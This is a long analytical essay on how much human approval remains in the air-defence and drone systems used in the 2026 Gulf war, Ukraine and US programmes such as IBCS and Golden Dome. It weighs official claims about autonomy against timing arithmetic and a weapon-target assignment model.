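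*Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said that US forces were letting some missiles through to save interceptors, but only where they judged that the strike would not endanger American lives. Israeli officials reportedly admitted in March that they were ignoring some cluster bomblets for the same reason. This is Iron Dome's rule applied to much more dangerous weapons. It is also applied with less certainty, because the same official said that some Iranian missiles can be steered, and the formula above does not work for a missile that can still turn.

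The need to ration interceptors also complicates the case for automatic fire, because a system that shoots at everything hostile runs out of them sooner. Someone has to decide which targets justify an interceptor. Commanders can write that judgement into the system's rules beforehand, as Iron Dome's users do when they define protected areas.

Other limits also had little to do with decision time. Iran damaged radars and communications at seven American military sites, including a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar, and later detection leaves less time for everything else. On 21 March Israeli crews tried several times to intercept two missiles heading for Dimona and Arad but missed, and nearly 200 people were injured. Cluster warheads have to be hit above the atmosphere, before they release their bomblets, and only Arrow-3 and the American SM-3 can do that in the region.

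Iran's launches fell from more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week, which Cicurel attributes to American and Israeli strikes on launchers. Israel soon faced only about ten missiles a day. Only the first days, then, resembled the saturation attack that planners fear, and for much of the spring the defenders' problem was maintaining supplies over a long war.

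### Whether approval was too slow

The rival view is that a large enough mixture of drones, missiles and decoys will make human approval the bottleneck. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can't cope* (2025) argues that an attacker can exceed the number of targets any defence can handle. This is surely true, but the limit could be in the radars, the launchers or the people. Turse's official said that Iran had overwhelmed American defences in July 2026 by using drones and ballistic missiles together. The official cited the missiles' speed, steering and resistance to jamming, as well as low stocks, but did not cite slow approval.

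Ballistic missiles take 12 to 15 minutes to reach Israel but only three to ten to reach Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the UAE. If detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight take two minutes, and a person needs ten seconds per approval, as in the earlier time budget, one officer in Israel has time for at least 60 approvals. Three officers could therefore have considered each missile in the October 2024 raid individually. On the same assumptions, an officer in the Gulf with three minutes' warning has time for six approvals.

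The UAE detected 137 ballistic missiles on 28 February. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports the UAE's claim that it intercepted all but five, which fell in the sea. If the missiles were spread evenly over the day, one arrived about every ten minutes, and an officer could have approved each interception separately. If 20 came at once towards the same city, one officer approving them separately would have been too slow. The daily totals don't show how closely together the missiles arrived. If the claim is roughly right, the need for approval didn't stop the batteries from firing, but officers may have approved interceptions in groups, several crews may have divided the missiles between them, or the batteries may have been on automatic.

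Drones present a different difficulty, because radars built to watch high altitudes often miss them when they fly low. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs over an hour to cover 200 kilometres, and those launched at Israel in 2024 took hours, but defenders may get only minutes of warning. Automatic approval would not have helped against a drone that no radar had found. By 3 March the UAE had reported that 57 of 812 drones fell on its territory, compared with one of 186 ballistic missiles, according to Reuters' *Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (2026).

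Decoys are the strongest argument that human approval is a bottleneck, but the 2024 raids did not test defenses against ballistic missile decoys. If ten missiles each release four convincing decoys, the defenders see 50 objects. At ten seconds per approval, approving them one by one takes 500 seconds instead of 100, and firing two interceptors at each object takes 100 interceptors instead of 20. Software that fires without approval would remove the delay but use up the interceptors sooner. Software that can tell missiles from decoys would avoid both increases, and a person could still approve firing at the ten missiles.

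The public record contains almost nothing about automatic fire. Gulf and American crews may well have used Patriot's automatic mode, which even Hawley accepts against ballistic missiles. Neither Cicurel nor Fainberg and Fadlon describe which mode any battery was in, what rules its crew had loaded or who could stop it from firing. The mistaken shootdown of three American jets over Kuwait doesn't clarify this, because accounts of who fired conflict. Central Command has refused to discuss even the number and scale of Iran's strikes on its bases, and it is less likely still to publish its firing settings.

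## Ukraine: interceptor drones, gun turrets and small swarms

It is easier to find out who does what in Ukraine's air defence than in the Gulf's. The Ukrainian air force publishes a count of Russian drones every morning, and officials and manufacturers explain in some detail how their newer weapons work. Those officials and manufacturers also want foreign money and customers, so their claims about performance need more checking than their descriptions of the controls.

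Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that flies to a target and explodes. Russia sends it with lighter drones, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, many of them decoys. Since June 2026 it has also sent growing numbers of jet-powered Shaheds. In the week of 22 to 28 November it launched more than 1,900 drones, about 273 a day, according to Ukrainian military figures in UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Ukraine shot down or jammed about 83 percent of them. It stopped 91 percent of the propeller drones and decoys but only 77.4 percent of the jets, which made up nearly six in ten of the drones launched, so jets accounted for about 255 of the roughly 325 drones it did not stop.

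Raids vary a lot in size. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), an anonymous tally, counted between 96 and 707 drones at a time in November. Russia launched 140 overnight from 28 to 29 November. By 7:30 a.m. Ukraine's air force had confirmed stopping 101, with strikes at 27 places and several drones still in the air (statement relayed by UA.NEWS, *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down*, 2026).

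Official counts don't always match. For October, UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's figures of 6,473 Shaheds launched and 4,859 destroyed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 long-range attack drones and decoys destroyed, more than the General Staff says Russia launched. Gerberas and decoys probably explain most of the gap. The General Staff's October interception rates were 89 percent for conventional Shaheds and 66 percent for jet-powered ones, which implies about 2,600 jet-powered Shaheds destroyed, close to the ministry's 2,688. Unofficial counts for November also differ. OBOZ.UA reports 5,990 drones and 87 percent stopped, while Owl Insight reports 6,421 and 82 percent, though it also lists more missiles shot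 down than launched. A monthly change of three or four percentage points could come from the counting alone.

Ukraine defends against drones with fighter jets, helicopters, surface-to-air missiles, jamming, interceptor drones and mobile fire groups (truck crews with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles). In May interceptor drones destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). Russia then sent jet-powered drones, which most existing interceptors were too slow to catch (The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*). Colonel Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, told AFP in October that fighter jets were now the main defence against these drones. Pilots sometimes shot down more than ten drones in a sortie, often with the cannon because Ukraine, like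 the Gulf states, has too few missiles (CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*).

### One interception, by hand and by computer

An interceptor drone is a small, fast aircraft that carries an explosive charge. A crew flies it into or beside its target. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) describes a crew of three or four. The pilot flies the drone, a navigator follows the target's movement and helps with aiming, and a technician prepares the launch. The crew depends on radar data that shows both the target and their own drone.

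In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), a pilot named Oleh describes being at his position from eleven in the evening until five the next day, in temperatures down to minus eleven. His crew launched when the Shahed was almost overhead. He found it with the interceptor's camera, closed in and destroyed it on the first attempt. Another crew told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, that a launch takes about 30 seconds and that they try to let a Shahed pass populated areas before they attack, so that the wreck doesn't fall on a house. Even if an automatic interceptor could recognise Shaheds perfectly, it would need a rule for when to delay an attack for this reason.

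Manufacturers are now automating the pilot's part of this work step by step. The P1-SUN, an interceptor that costs about $1,000, still needs a pilot for the approach. In a demonstration that DroneXL (2026) describes, the pilot flew it towards a decoy until the shape was clear on his screen, switched on tracking and let go of the sticks. The interceptor then steered itself, and he pressed a button for the final attack. The software on ZIRKA, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company NOCTIS, finds the object in the video and shows it to the operator for confirmation. Once he confirms, it corrects the course dozens of times a second, according to the makers' account in 24 Kanal.

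MaXon Systems has gone furthest in automating interception. Its interceptor connects to the national radar network, and the operator selects a radar track and gives the command to engage. The software then guides the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and attacks it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* claims that the system automates "95% of the full interception cycle" and passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region.

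That 95 percent doesn't measure how often the interceptor hits its target or who makes the decisions. Selecting the target might take only ten seconds of a ten-minute flight, less than 2 percent of the time, but it is the most important step in this debate. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* notes that no independent technical assessment of the interceptor is public. It also describes drones that destroy Shaheds "without human control" (in French), but explains a few lines later that human operators still decide which drone to engage.

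### One burst from a gun turret

Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a motorised mount. More than 12 now protect Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. Radar data directs the mount towards an object, and its camera picks the object up. Software then has to distinguish a Shahed drone from a bird, track the target, measure its speed and path, and calculate how far ahead to aim. The operator "simply monitors the system" while this happens.

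Aiming is the hard part. If a jet drone crosses a kilometre away at 150 metres per second and a bullet takes 1.5 seconds to travel that far, the gun has to point 225 metres ahead of the drone, and this lead changes constantly. Few gunners could judge it by eye at night. The developers told UNITED24 Media that a millimetre of play in a moving part can also throw the shots off by tens of metres at a distance.

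Faster drones can also cut a gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). This fits the turret's range, which Ihnat put at a little over a kilometre, because the imagined drone covers a kilometre in under seven seconds. An operator who noticed the drone only at that range and took ten seconds to approve the shot would be too late. But if radar tracked the same drone from 30 kilometres away, the operator would have more than three minutes to approve the shot before the drone came within range. The six-second reaction time is therefore a good argument for automatic aiming but a weaker one for automatic approval, at least where the radar works.

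The table shows who performs each step, as crews, officials and makers describe it.

| Step | Hand-flown interceptor | MaXon interceptor | Sky Sentinel turret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radar, then navigator and pilot | Radar, then software | Radar, then software |
| Identify | Pilot, by camera | Operator picks a track, software recognises the drone | Software |
| Decide | Crew | Operator | Unclear |
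| Steer or aim | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Detonate or fire | Pilot | Software | Unclear |

It is unclear who opens fire with the turret because public descriptions suggest different answers. The description of an operator who only monitors suggests that he can veto fire. However, the Kyiv Independent describes the artificial intelligence as a means of aiming, so the operator could still pull the trigger himself. Ihnat told AFP that the turrets "eliminate the human factor and deliver strikes", while the Kyiv Independent reported him saying on television that the technology had eliminated human error. He was probably talking about missed shots.

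### Why autonomy is growing

The largest raid in Owl Insight's November count had 707 drones. At ten seconds per approval, one person could approve attacks on all of them in just under two hours, and a dozen people could do it in ten minutes. If each interception takes ten minutes of flying, as ArmyInform's headline suggests, the raid needs 118 pilot-hours. The real requirement is much larger, because each pilot can reach only the drones that pass nearby. On these figures, flying takes 60 times as long as approving, so a manufacturer who automates the flying and leaves approval to a person has solved most of the problem. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* makes the same point, calling the pilot's workload a "hard ceiling" on interceptions in a mass attack.

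Pilots take time to train. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says Ukraine trains a small number of them, 5,000 last year, and that each operator depends on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications and bomb assembly. Software can reduce the pilot's workload, but it doesn't replace these support staff. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026), a white paper on preparing interceptor crews, predicts that AI will help pilots with detection and the final approach over time, but says such aids "cannot substitute for baseline fundamentals".

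Jamming is a different problem, and it matters most for attack drones near the front. The pilot flies by a video picture, and a jammer near the target can cut the radio link just when he needs it. The answer is to let him mark the target first and have the drone finish the flight alone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone, which the Russians had intercepted, in which it locks on to a target and continues after losing the signal. A person chose that target. After the link failed, though, nobody could call the drone off, even if there had been an hour to think about it. (Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can cut, so jamming doesn't always lead to autonomy.)

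A drone can also lose its link without Russian jamming. Many of the fast interceptors rely on Starshield, an American military satellite service, which was restricted from 14 to 24 October. During those days the share of jet drones shot down fell from 77 to about 74 percent, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank cited in Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. The fall is small enough to be noise, and neither figure fits well with the General Staff's 66 percent for all of October.

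There are good physical reasons to think a drone hits more often when it guides itself in the last seconds. If an interceptor flies at 80 metres per second and chases a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 50, it closes at 30 metres per second, so a pilot who first sees the Shahed 600 metres away has 20 seconds to line up. Against a jet-powered drone flying at 150, the interceptor has to attack from the front. The two then close at 230 metres per second, which leaves the pilot less than three seconds from the same distance. If his video arrives a tenth of a second late, the jet has already moved 15 metres from where he sees it, whereas a computer on board the interceptor doesn't have that delay.

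Good measurements are harder to find, because the interception rates Ukraine publishes combine every kind of weapon, and fighter aircraft account for much of the result against jet-powered drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* gives nearly 60 percent for one jet-powered model over three months and around 95 percent for conventional Shaheds in an earlier period. These figures don't isolate the effect of self-guidance. A useful test would compare hits per launch for the same interceptor against the same kind of target, with the software on and off. Until someone publishes one, the makers' claims are the only evidence of how large the improvement is.

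Self-guidance doesn't help an interceptor that can't reach its target. The head of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups, says that crews already use seven types of interceptor against jet drones and that the government has ordered well over a thousand of the new ones, but that manufacturers are still scaling up production (UA.NEWS's *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones*). Scaling up took half a year for earlier models. This autumn, the supply of fast interceptors limited Ukraine's defence against jet drones more than the number of pilots or the need for human decisions did.

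### Small swarms in attack

Attack drones need even more people. The smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article that ran under that title in The Straits Times. Two Ukrainian companies sell software that lets one operator use several drones at once.

With Pasika ("apiary"), made by Sine Engineering of Lviv, drones plan their own route to an area the operator has chosen, then circle there and communicate by radio until he tells them to strike targets he has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud said it had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. He may well be right, but the gain in speed comes from having several drones overhead before the assault starts, and the operator still picks the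 targets. Many of those targets will be soldiers, and General Murray wanted a human to stay involved in that case.

In Swarmer's first reported success, in September 2025, a single operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then engaged it automatically. The company says it has since tested up to 25 drones together. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems themselves, write in *NATO Drones* (2026) that the software works out which drone is in the best position to continue, given its location, payload and chances of survival. This is weapon-target assignment again, with the attacker's drones as the weapons. They write that the operator "confirms the target, and makes the final decision on whether to engage".

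They also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, about 110 a day. Robert Tollast writes for RUSI that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. Both statements can be true, because a mission with one drone counts towards the 100,000. The *Economist* article suggests that swarms may have played a role in a Ukrainian strike on 13 March, in which Russian commentators described 300 to 400 drones. That number is weak evidence of swarming, since enough crews could fly as many drones by hand.

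Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because of the radio networks. Three drones make three pairs that might need to exchange data, and 25 make 300. The Russian V2U avoids much of this exchange by giving each drone wings of a different colour. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over. But if it merely loses sight of the first, it may act before its turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. This can happen without any operator error, and it would be hard for an operator to notice in time.

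### A test without a human choice of target

In January 2026 a drone flew over a snowy test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. BAE Systems Bofors built the drone, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied its software. People set the mission and its limits, gave the drone a map they had drawn and pressed the start button, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A pilot with a working link stood by throughout but did not intervene.

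No person chose the vehicle, so this was a fully automatic engagement chain, with a human on the loop. It differs from Swarmer's groups in that step. The technical difference is small, because ZIRKA's software already finds an object and proposes it, and a programmer could remove the request for confirmation in an afternoon. The test doesn't show whether the ranking would work well in a war. The range held a few objects in snow, and TechRadar mentions no civilian traffic or decoys. The link also stayed up, so the flight didn't test how the drone would behave under jamming, which is the usual reason for wanting such a drone. BAE's account of the event does not mention the strike.

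### What officials say about approval

Ukrainian officials describe what the human operator does but don't promise to keep a human in that role. In *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov calls autonomy one of the key areas in modern air defence because it allows a faster response to massive attacks. He also says that the operator selects the target and gives the command to strike, so "autonomously" in the headline and in his description refers to a weapon with a human in the loop.

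The companies speak more openly about their plans. Oleksii Komlichenko, NOCTIS's development director, told 24 Kanal that the next stage is "automation with a transition to autonomy" and that he wants the fight against drones to depend less on the human factor. The next ZIRKA is to fly to the search area by itself and detonate automatically near the target. With both features, the operator would still have to give confirmation but would have almost nothing else to do.

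Other claims of fully autonomous strikes are also weaker once human involvement is considered. The drone in the intercepted video flew without its pilot only after it had locked on. RUSI counts 117 "partially autonomous" drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers. The V2U might be a stronger case, but the *Economist* article doesn't say who decides which target ranks highest.

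Ukraine could most easily drop human approval for its gun turrets, if it hasn't already. They reach only about a kilometre and shoot at small uncrewed aircraft. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022, and friendly fighters mostly fly above the turrets' range. The friendly aircraft most at risk would be Ukraine's own interceptor drones, which chase the same targets through the same air, but losing one costs money and kills nobody. Stray bullets are a danger whether a person or the turret decides to fire, because a heavy machine gun's rounds come down somewhere in the city.

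## Plans for networked defence against many attackers

A gun turret near Kyiv protects only what lies within about a kilometre of it. If forty drones approach one side of the city, the turrets on the other side have nothing to shoot at. Ships and missile batteries have the same weakness, because an attacker can saturate one of them while its neighbours' launchers stay full. Planners therefore want networks in which any radar can supply targets for any launcher and software assigns targets to launchers. A computer on a single ship only has to work out how to save that ship, but in a network it may also have to choose which ship, base or town gets an interceptor when there are too few for all of them.

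### Shared tracks at sea

The US Navy has pursued this idea the longest. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory conceived its network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), in the early 1970s and tried a prototype at sea in 1990. CEC carries radar measurements, whereas an ordinary data link such as Link 16 carries finished tracks, meaning one crew's estimate of where an aircraft is. Each ship uses the same software to combine the measurements from all the ships, so they all get the same composite track, which is accurate enough to guide a missile.

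A networked ship can fire at a target its own radar has never detected, which can give its crew more time. The ship in the earlier time budget detected a sea-skimming missile at 25 kilometres, which left 47 seconds for decisions. Suppose a second ship is 20 kilometres closer to the attacker and passes on what its radar detects. The first ship now has a track at 45 kilometres, which gives it 150 seconds. After the same 35-second deduction, its crew has 115 seconds for decisions, enough for eleven approvals instead of four. The interceptor must be able to find a target beyond the ship's horizon, as the Navy's SM-6 can with its own radar. In this case networking makes human approval easier, although it is usually used to argue for automation.

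CEC is in service on American Aegis ships and Australian destroyers. It supplies the track, and the firing ship's crew still chooses between the manual and automatic settings described earlier for Aegis. In a 2022 test, one Japanese destroyer tracked a ballistic missile and another shot it down. France has developed a similar network. In an Indian test in 2019, a single destroyer controlled the missiles of two destroyers, which moved control from one crew to another rather than to software.

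### The Army's network

In an older Patriot battery, one radar watches one sector of the sky and feeds a control station that commands only that battery's launchers. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman, connects radars, control stations and launchers in a shared network. Every connected radar sends its data to the whole network, and the crew at a fire-control station can assign a threat to any connected launcher, according to Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*. In a November 2022 test, a Patriot interceptor hit a target resembling a cruise missile without using a Patriot radar. If an attack destroys a radar or command post, other equipment on the network can take over its work. IBCS doesn't improve the interceptors themselves, so their range is unchanged.

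Poland had IBCS ready for operations in December 2025, and the US Army certified its first operational battery in South Korea on 18 November 2026. Northrop Grumman says the system is in full-rate production (*Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant*, Eurasia Review). A new version of the command post, housed in an expandable van, will have six workstations for operators and four for staff.

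There is little public evidence of how IBCS would cope with a large raid. In its last operational flight test, in October 2025, soldiers shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles with their first two shots, ExecutiveGov reports. That is a good result, but two missiles are too few to test the system against saturation. The Pentagon's testers at DOT&E put their main evaluation in a classified report in 2023. A year later they were still urging the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies listed in that report.

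The Army wants software to take over more of the operators' work. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, described the method in Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). His staff would first list what people do at every IBCS terminal and launcher, then identify the data behind each action. They would write down how those data lead to a decision and program software to follow the same reasoning. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to return the decision to a person because it lacked the authority to decide.

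Lozano said a main reason for this was to reduce the number of soldiers needed, and most of his examples were routine work. A launcher now needs a crew of two or three, whereas missiles in containers or in the ground might need a visit only every couple of weeks. He also wanted to automate the check that equipment clocks agree with satellite time. An army can automate all of that and still have a person approve every launch. Whether a person does will depend on where the army puts the trigger points, which Lozano did not specify.

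### Which interceptor takes which threat

Once launchers share targets, someone or something has to divide the targets between them. Engineers state this weapon-target assignment as a problem of minimising the expected damage *D*:

*D* = Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

*V*ⱼ is the damage that threat *j* would do if it got through. *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor from launcher *i* destroys it, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors that launcher fires at it. If the shots are independent, the chance that they all miss is the product of their individual chances of missing. Multiplying this by *V*ⱼ gives the expected damage from threat *j*. The software chooses the values of *x*ᵢⱼ that minimise the total expected damage from all threats, without assigning any launcher more interceptors than it holds.

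Suppose two threats are worth 10 and 5, and the defender has three interceptors that each hit 70 percent of the time. A threat has a 30 percent chance of surviving one shot, a 9 percent chance of surviving two, and a 2.7 percent chance of surviving three.

| Shots at the first threat | Shots at the second | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 5 = 5.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.45 = 3.45 |
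| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.135 = 10.135 |

When all the interceptors are equally good, a shortcut is to assign each one in turn to the threat where it prevents the most expected damage. The first goes to the larger threat, where it prevents 7 units, and the second goes to the smaller threat, where it prevents 3.5. The third goes to the larger threat, because a second shot there prevents another 2.1 units, compared with 1.05 for a second shot at the smaller. The result matches the table, with two shots at the larger threat and one at the smaller.

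Without coordination, separate crews may all choose the same target. If two ships have one interceptor each and both fire at the larger threat, the expected damage is 5.9. Firing at different threats reduces it to 4.5 without extra interceptors or better aim.

The number of possible assignments grows quickly with the number of threats. With four launchers, ten threats and one shot per threat, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576. A good algorithm can find the best of these quickly without trying them all. When launchers with different chances of success can combine shots at the same threat, no known method finds the best assignment quickly in every case, so the software may return a good one that isn't the best. An officer can't realistically check each pairing in a large raid.

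Officers can, however, judge the values assigned to the threats. In the example, if the first threat is worth more than about 56 instead of 10, the best plan is to send all three interceptors at it and none at the second. If the first missile is heading for a command centre and the second for a town, whoever entered those values has decided to leave the town undefended. The algorithm can't supply the values, and choosing them doesn't have to be done quickly, because commanders can argue about them months before an attack.

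*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler way to assign targets to defending drones in simulation. The attackers scattered in random directions, and the defenders had to reach them all. The rule assigned the nearest defender to the attacker that had got furthest, then the nearest remaining defender to the next attacker, and so on. This is easy to compute but can make defenders fly further than necessary. For example, on a straight line, one defender might be at −2 kilometres, the priority attacker at 0, a second defender at 1 and another attacker at 3. The rule sends the second defender to the priority attacker, so the first must fly 5 kilometres to reach the other one. If the defenders swapped targets, each would fly only 2 kilometres.

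In another simulation by Clark and colleagues, two armed swarms fought over a valuable target, and the result changed sharply around a certain number of defenders. Some attackers survived when there were fewer defenders than this, but almost all were destroyed when there were more. If real swarms behave this way, losing a few defending drones could matter far more than any improvement in decision speed. Clark and colleagues caution that these are properties of their models, which this work has not checked against hardware.

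### Golden Dome

The most ambitious plan is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the whole United States from missiles and other air attack. It would connect existing systems such as Patriot, THAAD and IBCS to new sensors and to interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets the president's order. Both figures are in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026) and El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

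Little of Golden Dome is in place. In August 2026 Guetlein announced a first operational site at Fort Story, Virginia, without saying which weapons would go there. The stage due by 2028 is meant to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike aimed at killing the country's leaders. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests this stage could consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska with additions, including Patriot and THAAD batteries. Twelve companies are developing the orbital interceptors, and prototype flights are expected in 2027.

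Guetlein's top priority for 2026 was a command system that acts as a "glue layer" over the existing ones (Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*). He says a test in autumn 2025 showed that the approach was right, but he won't describe the test, so outsiders can't tell what the software did or what people still had to approve. The human side of the system was also unfinished this autumn, when officials had yet to settle the roles of the three main operations centres (ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*).

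On 14 September Guetlein said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", and that as a threat accelerated "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who work in the industry and support the programme, quote these remarks in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* but object that he did not say who would set the level of automation. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and what it does with a track that might be either a launch or debris. An enemy who learned what changes the level of automation could also try to change it.

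The plans call for people to write and rehearse the rules for automatic launch long before an attack. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without anyone approving it. The advice is good, but the comparison is weak because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false launch uses up an interceptor and may hit something. The rules for launching therefore need a much higher standard of proof.

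The time people would have to decide depends on which layer is firing. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an orbital interceptor meant to hit it in that phase has to arrive before they stop. If detection and tracking take 45 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes two minutes (both invented numbers), a three-minute burn leaves 15 seconds for a decision. An officer might release the whole layer in that time but could not consider a hundred missiles individually. After burnout, the missile coasts for most of its roughly half-hour flight, so crews of ground-based interceptors have minutes to decide, at least against a small attack of the kind the 2028 stage is meant for.

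### How far officials would go

General Murray doubted that humans could react fast enough to drone swarms, partly because the drones could coordinate. In The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?*, he imagined small drones flying in different formations and keeping in step with one another. "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that," he said. He then asked whether a machine could make the initial decision about "which effectors are used or in what order" against a swarm with no people aboard. This is weapon-target assignment, where the case for machines is strongest. He did not propose that software alone should establish whether the objects were drones.

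Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, described two ways a system could handle swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones. It could quickly offer solutions to an operator, or it could "operate within a set of parameters". A person still approves the shots under the first option, whereas under the second they are authorised in advance. Speakers often fail to distinguish the two when they talk about machine speed.

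Officials made stronger claims about Golden Dome in 2025 and 2026. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argued that defence against massed missiles and hypersonic weapons needs fully autonomous command and control, with no human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, wants to replace systems that depend on human-speed decisions with a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

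A target of milliseconds is hard to justify for the whole chain. Cutting an approval from ten seconds to ten milliseconds is decisive against a Sunburn missile at the horizon but matters little against a missile half an hour away. Automating coordination between the services may save more time. *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (Defense One, 2025) cites an attendee who said the services still coordinate much of missile defence by hand, with people rushing to point radars and other sensors at new threats. Automating that work would not change who decides to fire.

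Lozano's trigger points conflict with Porter's view because Lozano expects some decisions to return to people during an engagement. Guetlein takes a position between them, in which the human role shrinks as the attack grows. He also told senators that the shield would "expand decision space" (Guetlein), meaning that leaders would have more time to choose a response if interceptors had stopped the first missiles. On that argument, automating decisions about interceptors preserves time for people to make far larger decisions.

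Lieutenant General Gainey, who in 2025 wanted software to select interceptors, retired in June 2026. In October he said that existing counter-drone systems don't fully address the complexity of coordinated swarms or the demands they put on operators, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*. He was describing a problem that needs more technical work, which is a more cautious claim than saying people have to be taken out of the engagement.

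Some forecasts describe less automation than their wording suggests. Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, spoke of "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" and of cutting a crew from a dozen to "two men in a can". He also said the software would recommend interceptions. If interceptors launch only after one of the two accepts a recommendation, that person is still in the loop.

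### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots. Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, grew out of an office for unmanned systems that Hegseth had created that summer. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads the project, which aims to have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. According to a memo of 30 November, a nominee for commander was due by 7 January (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

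The command doesn't exist yet. The president can establish it himself and notify Congress, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower purchasing powers, but that proposal may not survive in the final defence bill.

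Despite its name, the new command has said little about whether weapons will fire without approval. West and his deputy described its mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and winning the "cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons for less than they cost. Their deadlines concern career fields, legislation and appointments. The Army's plans under the project are more relevant, since they call for autonomous artillery and other "fires" by fiscal year 2028, but an autonomous launcher can drive and reload itself while a person picks the target.

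The command could still affect how automation spreads. On the day of the announcement, Ryan saw an opportunity for more unified use of drones, their communications and the software that analyses their data, and for faster work on counter-drone technology. A single buyer could make it easier for the services' systems to share tracks, but it could also give many units the same software with the same faults.

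### When the shared track is wrong

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crews of Gettysburg and Hessen each lacked information that somebody else had, so a shared picture might have stopped them from firing.

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown shows the opposite danger, since it began when batteries passed a false track to battalion headquarters. Even in that primitive network, the people who judged the track were separated from the launcher that fired on it.

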